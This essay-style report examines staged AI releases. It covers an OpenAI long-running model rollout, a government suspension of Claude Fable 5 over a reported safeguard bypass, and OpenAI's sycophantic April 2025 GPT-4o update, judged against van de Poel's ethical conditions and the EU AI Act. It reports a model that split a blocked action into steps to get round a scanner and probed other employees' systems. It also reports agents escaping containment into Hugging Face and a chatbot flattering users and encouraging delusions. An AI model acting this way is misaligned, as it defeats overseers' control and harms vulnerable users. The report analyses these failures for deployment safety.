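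Another problem was that OpenAI's controls examined actions one at a time. In a different incident, a scanner blocked one of the model's actions, and the model broke the task into steps that the scanner did not recognise. It wrote in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get round the scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so the scanner could have scored well in a component trial that tested single actions.

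OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer. This failure differs from deliberately getting round a control, so OpenAI needed the memory training as well as the new monitor.

OpenAI could have found all of these problems without a rollout by running longer tests with more realistic tasks, and it ran such tests afterwards. The rollout provided evidence that the company needed them, from work that its test designers had not thought to imitate.

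The replays that OpenAI used to check the repairs covered only known situations. The model also might not attempt the same misbehaviour again, because its behaviour varies and OpenAI could not recreate the original conditions exactly, so a replay without misbehaviour might not mean that the safeguard had improved. In one of the low-severity incidents that the new safeguards missed, the model searched through running computer systems without a good reason, including by trying to enter some that belonged to other employees.

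OpenAI deliberately made the first version of the safeguards cautious and has since adjusted them to interrupt less legitimate work. The safeguards were therefore changing during the several weeks without serious circumvention, and that record covers only this deployment. In the same month, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, so a careful rollout to staff could not make up for weak containment elsewhere in the company.

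### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in early June 2026. On June 12, the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order cited national security but gave no specific details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI.

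Government statements fit Anthropic's explanation but are less specific. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, quote a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government "to address risks associated with the Covered Models". The quoted passages do not mention a bypass, but Wingrove and Metz attribute the order to fears that people could get round the safeguards. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) links the government's concern to a report by Amazon researchers who claimed to have done so. Anthropic then worked with the government on a filter to block the reported technique. Together, this is strong evidence that doubts about the safeguards led to the suspension.

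It is much less certain whether those doubts justified it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* says that the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to provide an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic argued that the technique exposed only routine defensive work that other public models could also do. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, reviewed an analysis of the Amazon research and told reporters that he found no risk unique to Fable 5. The government may have had unpublished information, but the public evidence suggests a narrow bypass with limited consequences.

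Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had already spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards. The Amazon report described a narrower technique, which was consistent with that result, and Anthropic had said at launch that such techniques would exist. Willison had objected to Anthropic's 2025 trial because searching for universal jailbreaks could lead testers to undervalue partial ones. In June 2026, the government apparently considered a partial jailbreak sufficient reason to stop the release.

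Anthropic and the government had no shared standard for how serious a bypass must be to justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic warned that withdrawing models over any narrow bypass would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. Ignoring every non-universal bypass would also be a mistake, since one detailed answer could sometimes cause serious harm. A better rule would consider how much the bypass adds to what an attacker can already get elsewhere. After the suspension, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to assess jailbreaks.

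The government restored access in two steps. On June 26, it let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable even though it had more filters. This makes sense if the government treated vetting as a safeguard, because a small group of known defenders using a less restricted model may pose less risk than the public using a filtered one. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day.

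Anthropic says that the new filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers from the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also ran tests. The 99% figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the known weakness, but an attacker who knows about the fix can try something else. The figure gives little information about the rest of the pipeline, or about how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

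The first stage of Project Glasswing could not have revealed this weakness, because its users did not face Fable's blocking filters. Releasing Fable 5 to a small random share of the public would have tested the pipeline with those filters, but few of those users would have tried the technique. The Amazon researchers were more like the hired attackers in the sample stage gate. Their report would have been much easier to handle before hundreds of millions of people had access.

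### How well the stages worked as gates

OpenAI's long-running model is the only clear case among these releases in which evidence from one stage stopped further access. OpenAI paused the rollout after seeing the model misbehave while staff were using it. Before its partners had started work, Anthropic had already decided not to release Mythos Preview to the public, so that decision was a precaution rather than a result of the first stage. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of internal tests, and Fable 5 was already public when the government intervened.

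OpenAI's report on GPT-2 remains the fullest account of what a company learned between stages, including failed detectors, disagreements between studies and the limits of OpenAI's own monitoring. The published results from Project Glasswing mostly cover how many flaws the partners found, which helps judge the head start but not the safeguards. OpenAI's account of its long-running model explains the failures well but leaves out how common they were.

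The companies gave general conditions for expansion more often than measurable ones. OpenAI said in 2019 that actual misuse of GPT-2 would affect its release decisions, but it did not say how much misuse would delay the next model. Anthropic's condition for general access to Mythos-level cyber capabilities was "highly robust safeguards", which does not specify how robust they must be or who decides. In its November 2026 policy, OpenAI promised reviews before each stage, but all of its releases described here predate that policy.

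The public record may also be unrepresentative. Companies have more reason to publicise a pause that led to better safeguards and a successful return than a stage where they found nothing because monitoring was poor, or an expansion they approved despite bad results. Three or four detailed accounts therefore can't show how often stage gates work across the industry.

### Quiet rollouts without a comparison group

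OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2 during its nine-month release. Staging may have prevented some misuse, but few people may have wanted to misuse the model, or monitoring may have missed those who did. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what would have happened if OpenAI had released all four models in February.

Brown University's copy of GPT-2 offered a rough comparison because its creators published it without following OpenAI's schedule. Widespread misuse of the copy would have been some evidence that OpenAI's caution prevented harm. Solaiman and colleagues reported no significant move towards misuse of language models in the period they monitored, which makes low demand for misuse more plausible. But the copy probably attracted less attention than GPT-2, and the same monitoring could have missed misuse of both.

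Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access in April and about 150 more in June. Researchers could compare how quickly the two groups fixed serious flaws between those dates, but any difference might not be due to access. Anthropic chose the first partners for the importance of their software, and those partners may already have had better security teams. If Anthropic had more qualified applicants than it could admit at once, it could choose the order at random, as in a stepped-wedge release.

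Even if organisations get access in a random order, those still waiting benefit when a partner fixes a flaw in widely used open-source code. Comparing the two groups would then understate how much the programme helped. The comparison would work better for software that only one organisation uses. Researchers could measure the time from finding a flaw in that software to installing the repair, and compare the groups before the second one gets access.

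## When early users act as testers

Members of the public often don't know they are using something new, unlike the vetted partners and employees who received most of the restricted releases in the previous section. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people and encouraged bad ideas. The update had already passed an A/B test with real users. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, so this is one of the best-documented cases of ordinary users finding a fault that a company's tests had missed.

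### Did good changes fail together?

OpenAI updates a chat model by training it further on examples of good answers, then with reward signals, which score its answers and make high-scoring ones more likely. The company tests many adjustments separately, combines them in one model and evaluates the result. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update combined several changes, including changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

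Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (A sycophantic model, in the definition used by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, pursues human approval single-mindedly.)

Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a flattering answer one point below a candid one, and that each of three changes raises the flattering answer's score by 0.4 points. These numbers are invented and the example is simplified. The candid answer still scores 0.6 points higher with one change and 0.2 points higher with two, but with all three the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher. The model would therefore appear candid in a component trial of any single change.

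OpenAI calls this explanation an "early assessment" and says that each change "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and doesn't mention a combination of changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, also report that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their investigation for The New York Times drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

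The feedback signal alone could therefore have caused most of the trouble. If it were worth 1.2 points in the example, it would produce flattery on its own, and its component trial would still have looked good if nobody measured flattery. A factorial trial of the feedback signal and the other changes could distinguish between the two explanations. Neither account describes such a trial, so it is plausible but unproven that the changes were harmless separately and failed together.

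### What each test found

OpenAI did test the combined model. The table draws on its second account and on Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

| Test | What it examined | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on subjects such as health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
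| Comparison with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it felt off |

This was a combined trial, and it gave the wrong result because none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. Testing the whole model instead of its parts couldn't make up for that.

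The user comparison was especially unlikely to catch the problem because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the update had partly trained the model to earn. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model does better both in training and in the test meant to check the training. The failures of the training method and the test are therefore correlated, and a larger sample of users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong result.

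The accounts differ on how specific the experts' warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. In both accounts, OpenAI overruled the warning and launched the model because users in the comparison had liked it. The company now calls that the wrong decision.

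### Five days in April

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24 and completed it the next day. Neither account mentions an intermediate stage between the small comparison and the release to all users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

Users began complaining immediately. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of the model supporting delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough to act, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

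The public disliked a model that the trial users had preferred, probably because the two groups were judging different things. Someone comparing two answers may well choose the warmer one and tire of the warmth only after a weekend of it. OpenAI's first account fits this explanation, since the company admitted that it had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The rollback was quick but only partly effective. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. A rollback plan usually assumes that the previous version was safe, but the March version had a milder form of the same fault. It had also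 been the standard of comparison in the user trial, so doing better than it didn't show that a new model wasn't sycophantic. OpenAI released a less validating default model, GPT-5, that August.

### Faults that take a long conversation to appear

Bing Chat had shown a related problem in February 2023, when Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine. In extended conversations, the chatbot made threatening comments and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Tests made up of single questions can't find behaviour that develops over a long conversation, and early users were very willing to have long conversations with a new chatbot.

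The same gap was still there years later. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. It did so after the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, filed a wrongful-death lawsuit. Raine had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March and died in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family. That October, psychiatrists at Stanford University who compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o found the newer model better at recognising mental health problems, but still unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long exchange. (OpenAI says it has since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.)

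Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because reporters sought them out and there is no comparison group. The withdrawn update can't explain all of them either, because it was live for only a few days and such conversations continued through the spring and summer. The cases do suggest that the most serious harm was of a kind that complaints about flattery barely mentioned.

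Averages easily hide such harm. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about seven people in a trial of 10,000. The estimate does not show whether ChatGPT contributed. Detecting a rise in these signs from 0.07% to 0.1% would take about 150,000 users in each group, and the trial would also have to check for them. At the time of the April update, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not for psychological distress.

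### People who never joined

Users at least chose to open ChatGPT, but neither Raine's parents nor the relatives of the other people in the Times investigation had agreed to any trial.

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a clearer example because there were no early users. The containment around OpenAI's cyber evaluation failed, and Hugging Face, which had no part in the evaluation, bore a risk it didn't know about and couldn't have declined.

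In the argument over learning from deployment, neither developers nor critics who want more testing before release can assume that testing an unreleased model is safe for outsiders. If an agent can reach the internet, containment is one of the safeguards under test, and its failure could affect almost anyone.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, and treated GPT-2 with great caution as practice for that moment. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. OpenAI reasons that if each system resembles the last, the best way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one in real use. It adds that gradual release gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner.

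In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel starts from a dilemma that David Collingridge described. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows its social effects, and by the time they are clear it may be too entrenched to change. Van de Poel prefers to introduce technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. He doesn't think prediction can solve the problem, because surprises remain and people may focus on dramatic but unlikely scenarios. He regards gradual introduction as a social experiment, and argues that it needs ethical limits for the same reason that medical experiments do.

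OpenAI says a major lesson of the GPT-4o case was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. This supports the developers on one point, since it would be hard to learn in a laboratory how people use the product.

The case for using early users as testers is much weaker for sycophancy. A researcher had identified the risk in 2021, Anthropic had a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec (its published description of how its models should behave) discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning to see the company deploy a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones it wanted. Another former employee, Gretchen Krueger, had tested an earlier OpenAI model on questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing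 guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Learning from real use can justify exposing people to a risk that nobody could have found otherwise, but it is a poor reason to skip a test that a competitor had already built.

The argument about adaptation also depends on how developers release a change. People can adapt to a change if they know about it and it comes slowly. The April update reached everyone in about a day, and OpenAI later admitted that its release notes contained too little about what had changed.

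OpenAI gained information and, for a while, more frequent use. Most users got a somewhat irritating chatbot, but a few vulnerable people may have been drawn further into a crisis. A rollback restores the software, but it doesn't undo the harm to anyone who spent months believing a delusion.

The deeper disagreement is over whether progress will stay gradual. The commentary *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework* sees big advantages in iterative deployment, but warns that it could fail in the most dangerous situations, when something discontinuous happens. OpenAI partly agrees, calling lessons from earlier models useful but not definitive, and says it may limit future systems to trusted users or constrained environments if the risks become unacceptable. Both sides therefore accept that some models shouldn't go straight to the public, but they disagree about how reliably a developer will recognise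 such a model beforehand. Although the stakes were far lower, the events of April 2025 are not encouraging on that question.

### Van de Poel's conditions and the April update

Van de Poel thinks informed consent, the obvious ethical rule for experiments on people, works badly for new technology. Often nobody can list everyone who might be affected, and Hugging Face is a good example of this. Even with such a list, giving everyone a veto would let one person block something that greatly benefits the rest. The risks may also be unknown, in which case nobody can be fully informed.

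He therefore derives 16 conditions from the broader principles behind medical ethics (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice). The table applies shortened versions of these conditions to the April update.

| Condition | GPT-4o update |
| --- | --- |
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks | Not met: a sycophancy test was possible |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | Partly met: OpenAI watched feedback but didn't look for distress |
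| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | Met for the update, less so for the March version |
| 4. Reasonable containment of risks | Doubtful: experts' concerns didn't delay the launch |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Mostly not met: a small trial, then everyone |
| 6. Flexibility, without lock-in | Partly met: OpenAI could go back, but was reluctant to go back far |
| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Unclear |
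| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | Met: OpenAI had grounds to expect a more useful model |
| 9. Clear responsibilities | Doubtful: behaviour problems had no formal power to block a launch |
| 10. Subjects are informed | Not met: OpenAI gave no adequate account of the changes |
| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | No sign of any |
| 12. Subjects can influence the experiment | Partly met: complaints ended it, but users had no say in starting it |
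| 13. Subjects can withdraw | Partly met: people could stop using ChatGPT |
| 14. Vulnerable subjects are excluded or protected | Not met in any way that OpenAI reports |
| 15. Fair distribution of risks and benefits | Doubtful |
| 16. Harm is reversible or compensated | Met for the software, not for lasting harm to people |

Van de Poel warns against using the conditions as a checklist. They are obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, and counting how many were met would give a missing release note the same weight as a missing protection for suicidal users. The first condition probably matters most here. If OpenAI had run a sycophancy test and acted on it, most of the later questions about consent and fairness wouldn't have arisen.

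Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when there is little operational experience with it. The GPT-4o update fits that description, because there was very little experience of this version's personality with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI could reply that the update was routine, since people had used GPT-4o for almost a year, but OpenAI itself concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch.

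The eleventh condition seems too demanding if it applies to each release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and no parliament or public agency could usefully vote on each of them. A legitimate body could instead approve the rules that all updates must follow.

### What European law treats as a test

The European Union's AI Act regulates some experiments of this kind. Article 60 covers testing in real-world conditions, and Article 61 covers participants' informed consent. In the definitions reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60a*, such testing is a provider's temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. If the provider fulfils all the conditions, the test doesn't count as placing the system on the market.

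According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the original Act allowed real-world testing outside a regulatory sandbox for systems that are high-risk because of their purpose or field of use. A sandbox is a controlled programme run by an authority, and joining one can be complex and challenging for providers.

A 2026 amendment added Article 60a, which allows similar tests of high-risk AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws, such as those for vehicles. Each member state decides whether to adopt a framework for these tests, and must notify the European Commission before implementing it. The provider and an authority must agree on a plan that states the test's aims, methods, place, population, duration and monitoring. Most of the conditions in Article 60 also apply.

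The GPT-4o update would probably fall outside these testing rules. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, with no single intended purpose that would make it high-risk. OpenAI also meant the update to be permanent and supplied it as a finished commercial product, whereas the rules cover testing before that stage. The small user comparison before the release looked more like a test, but not of a high-risk system. A company that built a high-risk product on the same model, such as a tool for choosing job applicants, could come under Article 60 if it tested that product on real people before selling it.

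Oddly, a provider must address consent when it tries a high-risk tool on 200 people under Article 60, but these articles require no consent when a company changes the personality of a chatbot for 500 million people. The chatbot company still has other duties, including those in the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models. Extending Article 61 to every chatbot update would probably achieve little, because people would soon click to consent without much thought. The written plan required by the testing rules is a better model, because a company must state in advance what it is looking for and in whom.

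### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Telling users about a change takes little effort, and OpenAI promised in May 2025 to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. A user on OpenAI's forum had asked for roughly this in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, complaining that a post on Twitter was not sufficient. Specific notices would help people recognise and report a fault, but they can't mention faults that the developer hasn't found. There is little reason to think that general warnings protect anyone. ChatGPT already carried the line "ChatGPT can make mistakes", yet people in the Times investigation still believed what it told them about spirits and simulated realities.

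Opt-in trials deal with consent more directly. OpenAI said it planned to add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which interested users would give feedback before launch. In April, free-form criticism from a few thousand volunteers might have revealed the problem earlier, since the public took only a weekend to describe what the ratings had hidden. But volunteers for a new chatbot are probably more confident with technology than most people, so a successful alpha would be weak evidence about vulnerable users. Volunteers also cannot consent on behalf of third parties.

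Keeping vulnerable people out of early stages is difficult. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that those most at risk from constant validation include people prone to delusional thinking, possibly 5% to 15% of the population. For most of them, there is no record that a company could check. Age is easier to establish, and in late 2025 OpenAI was preparing age verification and a more restrictive model for teenagers. But if vulnerable people are excluded from every trial, the wide release will be the first test of how the system affects them.

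Testers can find faults before a release, without putting anyone at risk, by simulating conversations with users. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested GPT-5 with conversations that imitated mental health crises. It did significantly better than its predecessor but still faltered in conversations about feeling addicted to chatbots. Such tests depend on the testers knowing what a crisis looks like, and they don't replace monitoring after release.

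Fast reporting is the best supported of these remedies, at least for faults that everyone can see. Public complaints led to a rollback in under a week. In March 2025, Altman and other company leaders received a number of strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. He passed them on for investigation, but the less validating model didn't come out until five months later. People who enjoy what a chatbot tells them won't report it as a fault, so a useful reporting system also has to accept reports from relatives and doctors. The developer has to search for signs of harm itself too, as OpenAI later began to do for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which means more automated reading of private conversations.

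The Helsinki Declaration, one of the main ethical codes for medical research, calls for treatment and compensation when a trial harms someone. For chatbots, the nearest equivalent so far is a lawsuit. OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025. Courts can force a company to disclose what it knew, but a family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, which is difficult when the person was already unwell. A fund that paid without proof of fault would be quicker and would give developers a financial reason to keep early stages small. The GPT-4o record includes no such fund, so we can only guess how one would affect release decisions.

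The case for independent review rests mainly on what happened inside OpenAI, where the company's own experts sensed the problem but measures of popularity outweighed their concerns. The company has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the user comparison is favourable, which is an improvement if it holds under pressure. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A reviewer with no stake in that goal would find it easier to reject a launch. But an outside reviewer who had seen only the offline scores and the user ratings in April would very likely have approved the update, so access to the hands-on testers' doubts matters as much as independence.
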